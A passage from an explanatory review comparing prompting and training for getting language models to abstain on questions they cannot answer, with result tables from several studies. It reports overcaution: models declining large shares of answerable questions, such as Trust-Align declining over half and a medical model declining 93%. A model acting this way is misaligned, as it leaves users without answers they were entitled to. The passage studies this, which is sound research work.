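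Other results don't fit as well. After R-Tuning, Granite declined only 5% of questions at a penalty equivalent to 1.2, though its accuracy was still about 48%. The medical model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained had an accuracy of about 48% before they introduced the penalty, so λ = 5 was more than five times the critical value. The model declined 93% of questions but remained selective, with 87% accuracy on the rest. The formula predicts whether training initially pushes a model towards abstaining, but it doesn't reliably predict how often the model will end up abstaining or whether it will keep answering the questions it knows best. The GSM8K runs, which used one small model, also show only that the point of collapse is somewhere between 1.25 and 4 times the critical penalty.

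If collapse depends on whether the model's answers improve soon enough, a developer could start with a low penalty and raise it once they have improved. Bottman and Oblomkov found that this kind of schedule prevented collapse on their logic task, but they didn't try it on abstention. They also cite KARL, a 2026 method by Gao and colleagues that separates exploration from learning when to abstain. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed three-valued reward locked in excessive abstention early in training.

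### Training that reduces abstention

Training can also make a model abstain less, even if the developer doesn't intend this. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning never directly reinforces an abstention, because it rewards only correct answers. If any of the eight replies to a problem is correct, the average reward is above 0, so "I don't know" scores below average and becomes less probable. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal and nothing changes.

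Training can remove abstention even when it penalizes errors, if the penalty is too small. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, both models that Jha and colleagues trained stopped abstaining on the medical questions, which they had done about 7% of the time before training. A random guess among four options has a one-in-four chance of gaining a point and a three-in-four chance of losing one, so it also earns −0.5 on average, and abstaining could never do better than guessing.

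Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions described earlier, to compare models that had been through reasoning training with counterparts that hadn't. Mohamadi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention. More knowledge can't explain the reduction if the questions have no definite answer. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Song and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning made models refuse unanswerable maths problems less often. They restored refusal by adding such problems to the training and rewarding refusal only on those.

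Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues in which fine-tuning made models worse at saying "I don't know". Before the fine-tuning, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The probe still worked afterwards, so the models had apparently kept information about which questions they couldn't answer, but their answers no longer reflected it.

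### Released models

Models on the market differ greatly in how often they abstain on the same questions, as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. The table compares GPT-5-mini with the four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested. For those four, the shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the reported accuracy and score, so they may be off by a percentage point or two.

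| SimpleQA, plain questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined about half of the questions it didn't get right, GPT-5-mini declined three quarters, and Gemini 3 Pro declined almost none. But the models that declined more weren't always more reliable when they did answer. GPT-5 declined far fewer questions than GPT-5-mini but got far more right overall, and 53% of its answers were correct, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini.

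How often a model abstains also depends on the task. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 released models 1,273 medical questions from MedQA with "I don't know" as a fifth option, and none chose it, even with a stated penalty of 100. On the harder science questions in GPQA, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with no stated penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100, though responses to penalties in that experiment were generally weak.

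These comparisons are observational, so they can't show what caused the differences. A developer may change a model's size, training text and several stages of later training between releases. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the reward functions behind frontier reasoning models are not public. GPT-5-mini may decline more than o4-mini because OpenAI rewarded abstention, because it stopped rewarding guesses, or because of an unrelated change. To isolate the effect of a reward, a developer would have to train copies of the same model that differ only in that reward, as Mohamadi and colleagues did with much smaller models.

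## Which does better when both are tried on the same model?

In the first experiment to try both on the same model, training clearly beat an instruction permitting the model to say "I don't know". Of the questions the original model got wrong, the trained versions declined 1.4 to 2 times as large a share, and they also gave more correct answers. Later evidence is more mixed. In a 2026 test on questions about a video game, three models trained to abstain also declined many more questions that had answers. For one of them, a different prompt produced most of the change without training.

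### The first direct comparison

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested both approaches on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta chat model with 13 billion weights. In their permission instruction, they told the model that if it didn't know the answer, it was "appropriate to say" that it couldn't provide one. They compared the prompted model with four versions they had trained on TriviaQA: Absolute, two Confidence versions (one using numbers, the other words), and Multisample, which learned a mix of answers and refusals for each question.

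The table gives the results on 9,960 other TriviaQA questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions for which the reply contained the right answer, so it falls when a model declines a question it could have answered. J is estimated as prudence minus over-conservativeness. This assumes that if the changed model hadn't declined, it would have given the same answers as the original model.

| Llama-2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | J | Accuracy |
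|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, no permission | 0 | 0 | 50.00 | 0 | 73.71 |
| Permission instruction | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 | 0.21 | 64.70 |
| Absolute | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 | 0.38 | 71.30 |
| Confidence (numbers) | 61.11 | 12.38 | 74.37 | 0.49 | 69.80 |
| Confidence (words) | 58.91 | 10.68 | 74.12 | 0.48 | 73.34 |
| Multisample | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 | 0.52 | 68.88 |

All four trained versions scored higher on honesty and accuracy than the untrained model given the instruction. The Multisample version declined to answer the largest share of the questions the original model didn't know. The confidence-in-words version declined somewhat fewer of them, but its accuracy was within half a point of the original model's, while the instruction lowered accuracy by 9 points.

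Yang and colleagues didn't match coverage, so some of these differences could arise because the trained versions abstained more. The published scores allow a rough check. The original model got 73.7% of the questions right and 26.3% wrong. With the instruction, it declined 12.5% of the questions it had got right and 33.8% of those it had got wrong, or about 18% of all questions. The same calculation gives about 20% for Absolute, or slightly less if training corrected some wrong answers, because the prudence score leaves those questions out.

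Absolute had nearly the same coverage as the instruction, but it declined more of the questions the original model got wrong and fewer of those it got right. Its advantage therefore can't come from abstaining more, although better answers might explain part of it. Multisample declined up to 30% of the questions, so its lead over the instruction is harder to interpret.

### Does training cause less false abstention?

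Yang and colleagues say that their training methods cause less false abstention than the prompt. On TriviaQA, this is true of three of the four versions, with Multisample the exception. For the Confidence in numbers version, the difference is only 0.12 percentage points, or about 9 of the roughly 7,300 questions the original model got right.

The claim fails on the other sets, on which the model was tested without further training. One, Non-AmbigQA, contains 5,325 factual questions with unambiguous answers. A second asks who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023, which the model shouldn't know. A third contains 1,000 easy questions that the model wrote and had already answered correctly.

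| | Non-AmbigQA: prudence | Non-AmbigQA: over-conservativeness | Non-AmbigQA: J | 2023 papers: declined | Easy questions: declined | Easy questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission instruction | 19.81 | 5.03 | 0.15 | 28.9% | 1.5% | 96.8% |
| Absolute | 30.98 | 9.80 | 0.21 | 34.2% | 8.0% | 95.9% |
| Confidence (numbers) | 47.30 | 12.22 | 0.35 | 87.3% | 5.1% | 96.0% |
| Confidence (words) | 51.11 | 13.62 | 0.37 | 79.9% | 3.6% | 96.8% |
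| Multisample | 64.73 | 24.37 | 0.40 | 86.2% | 9.4% | 96.2% |

On Non-AmbigQA, every trained version declined two to five times as many of the questions that the original model got right as the prompted model did. The trained versions still score higher on J, because the prompted model declined so few of the questions that the original model got wrong.

About 80% of the prompted model's abstentions were justified, meaning that the original model had got those questions wrong, and the figure was about the same for the trained Confidence in numbers model. But the prompted model declined only about 12% of the questions, while the trained one declined about 30%. A model usually runs out of clear cases as it declines more, so being right equally often at 30% suggests that the trained model was better at choosing which questions to decline.

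The training methods differed more on the questions about 2023 papers. The Absolute version declined only 5 percentage points more of them than the prompted model did, while the other three versions declined 80% to 87%. Training on simple known and unknown labels therefore added little to what prompting achieved here. Yang and colleagues think the other versions did better because their training examples also reflected how often the model had been right.

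The count of false abstentions on the easy questions includes some correct answers. Multisample declined 9.4% of these questions, so it can have given a plain answer to at most 90.6%, yet its accuracy was 96.2%. At least 56 of its 94 "abstentions" must therefore have contained the right answer, as must at least 39 of Absolute's 80. The program that detected abstentions searched for phrases such as "I apologize", so it counted a hedged correct answer as a refusal. A user would lose less from these replies than the over-conservativeness score implies. It isn't clear how often this happened on the other question sets.

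### What "training" means in this comparison

Like the prompted model, the trained models received an instruction permitting them to abstain, both in training and in the tests on factual questions. The comparison is therefore between the instruction alone and the same instruction combined with training. It shows that training added a lot to the instruction's effect, but not how often the trained models would have abstained without the instruction.

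Training can also cancel an instruction. Yang and colleagues trained a model to give the reference answers to questions it didn't know, and it then declined none of the TriviaQA test questions. Their description suggests that this model also received the permission instruction. If so, the training cancelled an instruction that had made the original model decline a third of the questions it didn't know.

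They did leave out the instruction when they tested whether abstention training made the model less helpful. Two language models rated replies to 1,320 requests for things like summaries, emails and computer code on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4's average rating was 8.62 for the unchanged model, 8.61 for Confidence in words and 8.56 for Multisample. The other judge's ratings fell by at most 0.04. Among the types of task, GPT-4's ratings fell most for code, from 6.1 to 5.7. Training therefore reduced helpfulness only slightly, but these weren't factual questions, so the test doesn't show how often the models abstain without the instruction.

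### Other models and other prompts

Most of these results come from one model, but Yang and colleagues also compared the instruction with "Confidence in words" on five others. All six models date from 2023. Each pair of figures in the table shows the prompted model's result first and the trained model's second.

| TriviaQA, prompted / trained | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
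| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 62 / 56 | 37 / 11 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 45 / 68 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 34 / 59 | 13 / 11 | 0.21 / 0.48 | 65 / 73 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 18 / 51 | 5 / 7 | 0.13 / 0.45 | 79 / 83 |
| InternLM-Chat-7B | 35 / 57 | 23 / 15 | 0.11 / 0.42 | 29 / 38 |
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 0 / 51 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 0.37 | 1 / 50 |
| Baichuan2-Chat-7B | 15 / 65 | 5 / 16 | 0.10 / 0.49 | 58 / 51 |

Training gave a higher J than prompting on every model. Its results were also fairly similar across models, with J between 0.37 and 0.49, whereas the same instruction made the smallest Llama decline 37% of the questions it could answer and had much less effect on the largest. Training led to less false abstention than prompting in three of the six models, but more in Llama-2-Chat-70B and Baichuan2. The trained Baichuan2 also gave fewer correct answers than the prompted one.

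The Qwen result isn't a fair test of prompting, because the instruction stopped the model from giving valid replies. A developer who saw an accuracy of 1% would try another wording. Yang and colleagues used only one, although Moon's experiments show how much the wording can matter. Moon also trained a model that didn't beat the best prompt. The gap of about 0.3 in J is therefore between training and this particular instruction.

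Prompting can also take several steps. In the prompting method from *HonestLLM* (2024), the model first answers the question as usual, then states what confuses it or what outside information it would need, and finally uses both replies to write a better answer. The paper also includes a fine-tuning method. *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (2025) adds a step in which the model criticizes its own answer, again without training. These methods aim for replies that admit the model's limits and still give useful guidance, so counting "I don't know" replies would miss part of what they are meant to improve. They also need several replies for each question, which makes them slower and more expensive than a permission line.

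Even after training, almost all of the abstention disappeared when Yang and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Llama-2-Chat-13B declined 1.5% of its unknown questions with the instruction, 2.6% after training with Confidence in words and 9.5% after training with Multisample. The training questions had no answer options to choose from, and on a multiple-choice question a model can always pick one.

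With 284 multiple-choice examples added to the 8,000 training questions, Multisample declined 79% of the unknown questions, but also 45% of the known ones. J rose from 0.05 to 0.34, while accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. The same examples changed the confidence-in-words method much less, and it declined 15% of the unknown questions and 5% of the known ones. How well abstention training carries over to a new format may therefore depend on the method and on whether the training includes a few examples in that format.

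### Comparing several kinds of training

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, compared prompting with a wider range of training methods. They used Llama-2-7b-chat and built their training set from TriviaQA. They prompted the model to "only reply with 'I don't know'" if it didn't know the answer. For supervised fine-tuning they used the questions without this instruction, so their comparison is closer to one between prompting and training alone.

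They also tried several methods based on preferences between replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer supplies two replies to the same question and adjusts the weights to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. When the model knew the answer, they preferred its correct answer to a refusal, and when it didn't, they preferred a refusal to its wrong answer.

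Two more methods used a reward model, a second model trained to score replies. One had the first model write ten replies and kept the one with the highest score. The other used the scores in reinforcement learning. Another method was a form of supervised fine-tuning that put a number in the prompt to set how cautious the model should be.

Cheng and colleagues found that the prompt helped to some extent, but the model still gave many wrong answers and declined many questions it knew the answers to. Supervised fine-tuning considerably reduced the total number of these mistakes but made the model too cautious. DPO reduced the excess caution. At best, the trained model handled 78.96% of the test questions correctly, either by giving the right answer or by declining when it didn't know.

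DPO may have helped because it directly penalizes unnecessary refusals. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the reply it should give, without marking a refusal as worse than a correct answer to the same question.

These results are hard to compare with those of Yang and colleagues because the two papers define "known" differently. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if the model got it right at least once in ten attempts, while Cheng and colleagues required all ten answers to be correct. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained the model to decline even a question that it got right nine times out of ten. If a correct answer scores 1 point and declining scores 0, declining such a question is better only when a wrong answer loses more than 9 points. Their test counts both declining it and answering it correctly as successes.

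This gives training an advantage that has little to do with self-knowledge. The training examples show the model how confident it must be to answer, while the prompt only instructs it to decline "if you don't know". A prompted model that is 90% sure has no reason to decline under that instruction, but it loses credit whenever its answer is wrong. Telling it to answer only when almost certain would make the comparison fairer, although the small models in Moon's experiments mostly failed to follow such thresholds.

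### Prompted and trained confidence

Instead of training a model to abstain, a developer can train it to estimate whether its answer is right, then withhold answers whose estimates fall below an external threshold. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared prompted and trained estimates in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They measured confidence, not abstention. The original model wrote the answers in every condition, so better estimates can't be due to better answers.

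The prompted estimates were P(True) and verbal confidence. To train an estimate, the researchers had a model answer questions from a mix of existing benchmarks and marked each answer right or wrong. In the simplest version, a small network learned to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal features, without changing the model. In two other versions, they also trained a small set of added weights that altered those features.

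The training used about 20,000 graded answers, but a thousand were enough to beat the prompted estimates. The models were Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. The tests used MMLU in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the answer options.

On the open-ended questions, the prompted estimates were generally far from the models' actual accuracy, and they were no closer in more capable models. They got slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones as capability increased, but even the best model's prompted estimates did this much worse than the weakest model's trained ones. The small network was enough to beat the prompted estimates on multiple-choice questions, but doing so on open-ended questions required changing the model's features.

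Training can make a model's confidence estimates more realistic without making them much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kapoor and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept the trained model's predictions close to those of the original. This reduced the average gap between estimates and actual accuracy from 29.9 to 10.8 percentage points, but the chance that a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. The term would therefore have made little difference to a rule that withholds the least certain fifth of answers, but would have greatly improved a rule that withholds every answer below 75% confidence.

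The paper also found that a capable model could learn to estimate whether another model's answers were right, without access to that model's internals. So the training may largely teach a model which questions and answers tend to be unreliable, and less about its own ignorance than the paper's title suggests. This makes no difference when an external threshold is applied to the estimates, as long as they are good. It matters more when the model itself has to decide whether to answer, because earlier experiments found that models often fail to act on the confidence they have.

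### Trained models with retrieved documents

The comparisons so far favour training, but they use models from 2023 and 2024 and mostly test what a model remembers. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested newer abstention methods on questions about the video game Minecraft. A search system gave the model five passages from the game's wiki with each question. The model could use these passages or its own memory, and was prompted to decline if neither contained the answer.

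Thakur and colleagues wrote 700 questions that older wiki pages could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only after March 2025. The search system had no access to the newer pages. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives, but the available pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond. The correct reply is that the information is missing. They gave no credit for claiming that copper horse armor doesn't exist, because the model had no way of knowing that.

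Thakur and colleagues tested three models trained to abstain, all based on the open model Qwen2.5. Developers had trained Trust-Align 3B and 7B on preferences between replies, and Abstain-R1 3B with reinforcement learning. Abstain-R1 has its own prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, so they also ran its base model, without the added training, using that template.

In the table, answer accuracy is the average score on the 700 answerable questions, with half credit for a partly correct answer and none for an abstention. The last column is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. It resembles J but groups questions by whether the older pages contain the answer, not by whether the model would get them right. The two attempt rates marked "about" are calculated from the reported accuracies.

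| | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: attempted | Answer accuracy | Difference in abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 0.33 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 0.53 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Abstain-R1 template | 75.7% | 75.9% | – | 0.52 |
| Abstain-R1 3B, same template | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | 0.61 |

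Both Trust-Align models declined nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions, but also more than half of the answerable ones. The difference between the two rates was unchanged in the 3B model and fell from 53 to 32 percentage points in the 7B model. On this measure, the training made the models more cautious but no better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

The fall in answer accuracy makes Trust-Align look worse than it is for someone who cares about errors, because the measure counts an abstention as a wrong answer. The 7B model declined 401 answerable questions, on which its base model scored an average of 52.4%. If a correct answer earned one point and an abstention earned none, declining those questions would be the better choice on average if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.1 points.

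There is still no sign that the trained models became more reliable when they did answer. Trust-Align 7B scored 57.4% on the answerable questions it attempted, while its base model attempted nearly all of the answerable questions and scored 60.5%. The questions Trust-Align 7B declined were somewhat harder than those it attempted, so the base model would have scored about 65% on the ones Trust-Align 7B attempted.

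These models were also tested on a different task from the one they were trained for. Trust-Align was trained to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer, but this test also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1's training included no retrieved documents. Thakur and colleagues therefore present the results as a measure of how well the methods carry over to a different task, not how well they do the task they were designed for. Yang and colleagues' main test was closer to their training, since both used TriviaQA.

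### How much of the change came from the prompt

Abstain-R1 is the closest comparison in this test, because its base model ran with the same template. The template alone raised abstention on the unanswerable questions from 36% to 76%, and training raised it further to 88%. The template also caused most of the drop in attempts at answerable questions, from about 98% to 76%, and training lowered the rate to 73%. If the base model had run only with the ordinary prompt, both changes would have appeared to come entirely from training.

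Training still helped. It raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 12 percentage points and lowered attempts on answerable ones by about 3. That is a much better tradeoff than the template's, which raised abstention by 40 points and lowered attempts by 22. Thakur and colleagues don't report the base model's answer accuracy with the template, so it isn't clear whether training also affected accuracy.

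Thakur and colleagues, however, conclude that training moves a model along the existing trade-off between attempting answerable questions and abstaining on unanswerable ones, not beyond it. They compared the three trained models with 40 other configurations (models with their optional step-by-step reasoning on or off). At each rate of attempting answerable questions, they found the highest abstention rate on unanswerable questions that any of the 40 reached, and the trained models were at or near these maximums. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, declined as many unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 while attempting 79% of the answerable ones.

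But the line consists of other models, many of them much larger, so it doesn't show what Qwen2.5 3B could do by becoming more or less cautious. At an attempt rate of about 98%, the best of the other configurations declined 74% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen2.5 3B declined only 36%. It started well below the line, so reaching it with Abstain-R1's template and training was an improvement for a model of that size. Still, the result shows that a developer who can choose any model may get the same behaviour without abstention training.

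A prompt can also produce much the same pattern as Trust-Align. In a separate test, Thakur and colleagues gave six open models a single passage for each question and told them to answer only from that passage. Depending on the model and its settings, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the ordinary prompt, which lets a model use its own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. The answer came from the passage for just 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the stricter instruction had to decline many of them.

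Supplying documents had a better effect than either change. Across the 40 configurations, adding the five passages raised the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 17% to 56% and the share of answerable questions attempted from 91% to 97%. The prompt's wording also changed slightly, so the passages may not account for all of the improvement. When the models could request up to two more rounds of passages, abstention on the unanswerable questions fell to 46%, and accuracy on the answerable ones rose by less than one point.

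## Does training improve the abstaining or the answering?

When a trained model makes fewer errors than a prompted one, the comparison rarely shows how much of the difference comes from abstaining better and how much from answering better.

In Yang and colleagues' 2023 tests of Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model given the permission instruction declined 12.5% of the questions it had originally got right. That alone should have lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points, and it fell by 9.0. The trained version called Absolute declined 9.9% of those questions, which should have lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, but accuracy fell by only 2.4. The difference of about 5 points must have come from questions the model newly got right or from "abstentions" that contained the right answer. The published scores don't show how much came from each.

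### Splitting risk into two parts

Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula that tracks what happens to each of the original model's answers. Whether the original answer was right or wrong, the trained model may answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline the question.

Suppose the original model gets a share e of N questions wrong, and the changed model answers a share c of them. The number of wrong answers left is

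eN − (answers corrected − answers spoiled) − (wrong answers now declined).

Dividing by cN, the number of questions the model still answers, gives the risk:

risk = e/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D.

A is the answering gain, which is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of questions still answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues call A answering ability and D distinguishing ability. If two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, e and c are the same for both, so any difference in risk must come from A or D.

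The model in the earlier example gets 60 of 100 questions right. With the instruction, it declines 20 questions, 15 of which it had got wrong, so D is 0.75. Its other answers don't change, so A is 0. The risk is 0.4/0.8 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.75, or 31%.

Now suppose training makes the same model decline 20 questions, only 14 of which it had got wrong. Training also corrects six of the remaining wrong answers and makes two right answers wrong. D is 14/20, or 0.70, and A is (6 − 2)/80, or 0.05. The risk is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.70, or 27.5%. The trained model makes fewer errors even though it is worse at choosing which questions to decline.

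The weight on D depends on coverage. One point of D changes risk by a quarter of a point when a model answers 80% of questions, and by four points when it answers 20%.

The split adds up exactly, but D classifies abstentions by whether the original model answered correctly, not by whether the trained model would have. If training turns a correct answer into a wrong one and the model then abstains, the abstention counts as unjustified even though it prevented an error. An abstention counts as justified if the original model was wrong, even when the trained model has learned the right answer. D therefore only approximates how well the trained model's abstentions match the errors it would have made.

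### TruthRL against a threshold

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025), the paper that introduced it, compares methods by a truthfulness score. According to Zhang and colleagues, the score is accuracy minus hallucination rate, so either better answers or better abstentions can raise it.

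They trained three open models on each of three sets of factual questions, for a total of nine settings. The sets were PopQA, TriviaQA, and Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google searches. For comparison, they applied an external threshold to the untrained models' answers, set so that the trained and untrained models answered the same share of questions.

They tried three confidence signals: the average log-probability of the words in the answer, P(True), and semantic entropy, which was the strongest. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. To compute it, they sampled ten extra answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0. If the answers split evenly into two groups, it is 0.69, which suggests the model is unsure.

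In the table, the share of questions the original model got wrong is calculated from the reported risks. If a model declined questions at random, the same share of its abstentions would be justified.

| | Coverage | Originally wrong | TruthRL's answering gain | Justified: TruthRL | Justified: answer probability | Justified: P(True) | Justified: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
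| Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | 51% | 67% | 6.5% | 87.4% | 67.9% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 20% | 80% | 5.3% | 91.8% | 78.9% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73% | 40% | 6.1% | 86.2% | 43.8% | 75.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, NQ | 50% | 63% | 4.7% | 84.9% | 65.3% | 79.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20% | 78% | 1.2% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 78% | 33% | 3.3% | 83.7% | 39.7% | 66.0% | 83.6% |
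| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | 77% | 49% | 6.6% | 78.2% | 59.4% | 68.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 43% | 65% | 9.1% | 86.9% | 69.7% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 90% | 19% | 2.8% | 70.7% | 34.5% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| *Mean* | *56%* | *55%* | *5.1%* | *84.3%* | *59.5%* | *74.8%* | *84.6%* |

On average, 84.29% of TruthRL's abstentions were justified, compared with 59.47% for the threshold on answer probability. Declining at random would have averaged about 55%, so the threshold was barely better than chance and is a weak baseline for judging training. On PopQA, the threshold did slightly worse than chance for both Qwen models. This may be because the models reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning has settled on a name, that name is highly probable whether or not it is right.

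With semantic entropy, 84.64% of the untrained models' abstentions were justified. The share for TruthRL was about the same, differing by less than 1.4 points in every setting.

TruthRL's remaining advantage was in its answers. Its mean risk was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the untrained models with semantic entropy. By the formula, better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by an average of 5.07 points, while slightly worse choices about which questions to decline raised it by about 0.7 points. The answering gain was positive in all nine settings.

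In one setting, Qwen3-8B on PopQA, the untrained model with a threshold had a lower risk than TruthRL (28.5% against 31.5%). Qwen3-8B answered only 20% of the questions, so TruthRL's one-point deficit in justified abstentions raised its risk by about 4 points, while its better answering lowered it by only 1.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues point to a similar finding about classifiers. In 2023, Feng and colleagues found that when a classifier learned to reject some inputs, its improvement could come from classifying inputs better rather than from getting better at choosing which ones to reject.

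The experiment has no prompt-only condition. TruthRL's prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, while the untrained models' prompt only requested an answer. The results don't show how well the untrained models would have chosen between answering and abstaining if they had received the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues also left out questions on which any method gave an unusable reply, such as one in the wrong format. Most of these replies came from the untrained models, so those models would do somewhat worse in practice than the table suggests.

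### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, a developer could train a model only to answer well and use an external threshold to decide which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach, which they call TAPS. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then filtered the answers by confidence. TAPS still trains the model's weights, but it doesn't train the model to abstain.

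They compared it with three methods that train models to abstain: R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. UCPO, a 2026 method by Zeng and colleagues, adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. For filtering, they used either semantic entropy or a probe fitted to predict whether the model's answer is right.

Each row of the table gives mean risk over the nine settings at the coverage of the abstention-training method. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

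| Mean risk at matched coverage | Abstention training | Untrained, semantic entropy | Untrained, probe | Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 27.45% | 31.22% | 31.37% | 27.27% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

Accuracy training followed by filtering with the probe had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 lower than UCPO. The advantage over TruthRL is the least secure because it comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL had a lower risk by an average of 0.3 points.

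R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than a threshold on the untrained models. R-Tuning's training data may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues used a version that trains the model to give the reference answer to every question, including those it originally got wrong, and then say whether it is sure or unsure. Training on those questions may encourage the model to make things up, as Yang and colleagues suspected.

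Accuracy training increased the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Some of this gain may come from learning the kind of answer used in each question set, because each model's training and test questions came from the same set. The training also made some confidence signals worse, especially in Llama. On NQ, at R-Tuning's coverage, Llama's risk with semantic entropy rose from 32.1% to 34.8% after accuracy training, but with the probe, refitted after training, it fell from 31.5% to 28.3%.

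A developer can also filter the answers of a model trained to abstain. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues used a probe to filter TruthRL's answers. On TriviaQA, this did about as well as accuracy training plus filtering. On the other two sets, it sometimes did better at low coverage but did worse near TruthRL's own coverage. Filtering can only reduce coverage further, because it can't recover an answer the model declined to give.

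### A threshold on unchanged models

Moon compared an external threshold with a prompt, which the experiments above did not do. The 12 small checkpoints were prompted never to abstain, answered 500 questions, and then rated each answer by P(True).

Moon rescaled P(True) with a curve that converts each score into the share of similarly scored answers that were right. Moon divided the questions into five parts and rescaled each part with a curve fitted on the other four, so that a question's own label was not used to rescale its score. An answer counted only if its rescaled score was above t.

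The prompted models received the scoring rule and the "I abstain" line. The table gives points per 100 questions. The value of t determines the penalty for a wrong answer, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

| | Answered: "I abstain" line | Answered: threshold | Right, among answers given: line | Right, among answers given: threshold | Points: line | Points: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
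| t = 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 5 | 18 |
| t = 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 3 | 5 |
| t = 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −5 | 1 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored higher than prompting for all 12 checkpoints because it let through far more answers, not because it selected them better. The prompted models were right 82% of the time when they answered, but a scoring rule that requires only 50% certainty rewards answering many more questions.

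The other differences are less certain. At 0.75, the data are consistent with no difference. At 0.9, the threshold had a small advantage, but Moon calculates that regrading about three replies per checkpoint would erase it. A perfect selector would have scored about 47 points at every threshold, so both methods missed most of the possible gain.

These results used labels from the same mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions as the test. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the threshold did much worse. At t = 0.75, the model with the threshold answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored about 26 points below declining everything, while with the "I abstain" line it scored about 2 points above. For the threshold's score to be that low, only about 52% of the answers it let through can have been right, though it was supposed to let through only those with a better than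 75% chance of being right.

Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of answers, so the error came from where the threshold was placed. A given P(True) score corresponded to a higher chance of being right on TriviaQA than on PopQA, so the curve from TriviaQA made PopQA answers look too reliable. The curve from PopQA made the threshold too cautious on TriviaQA, but the threshold still beat the line there at t = 0.5, with no clear difference at t = 0.75.

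To match coverage, Zhang and colleagues ranked all the answers to the test questions and kept the required number. But a developer has to fix the cut-off before new questions arrive, and those questions may be harder than the ones used to set it.

### What a threshold costs

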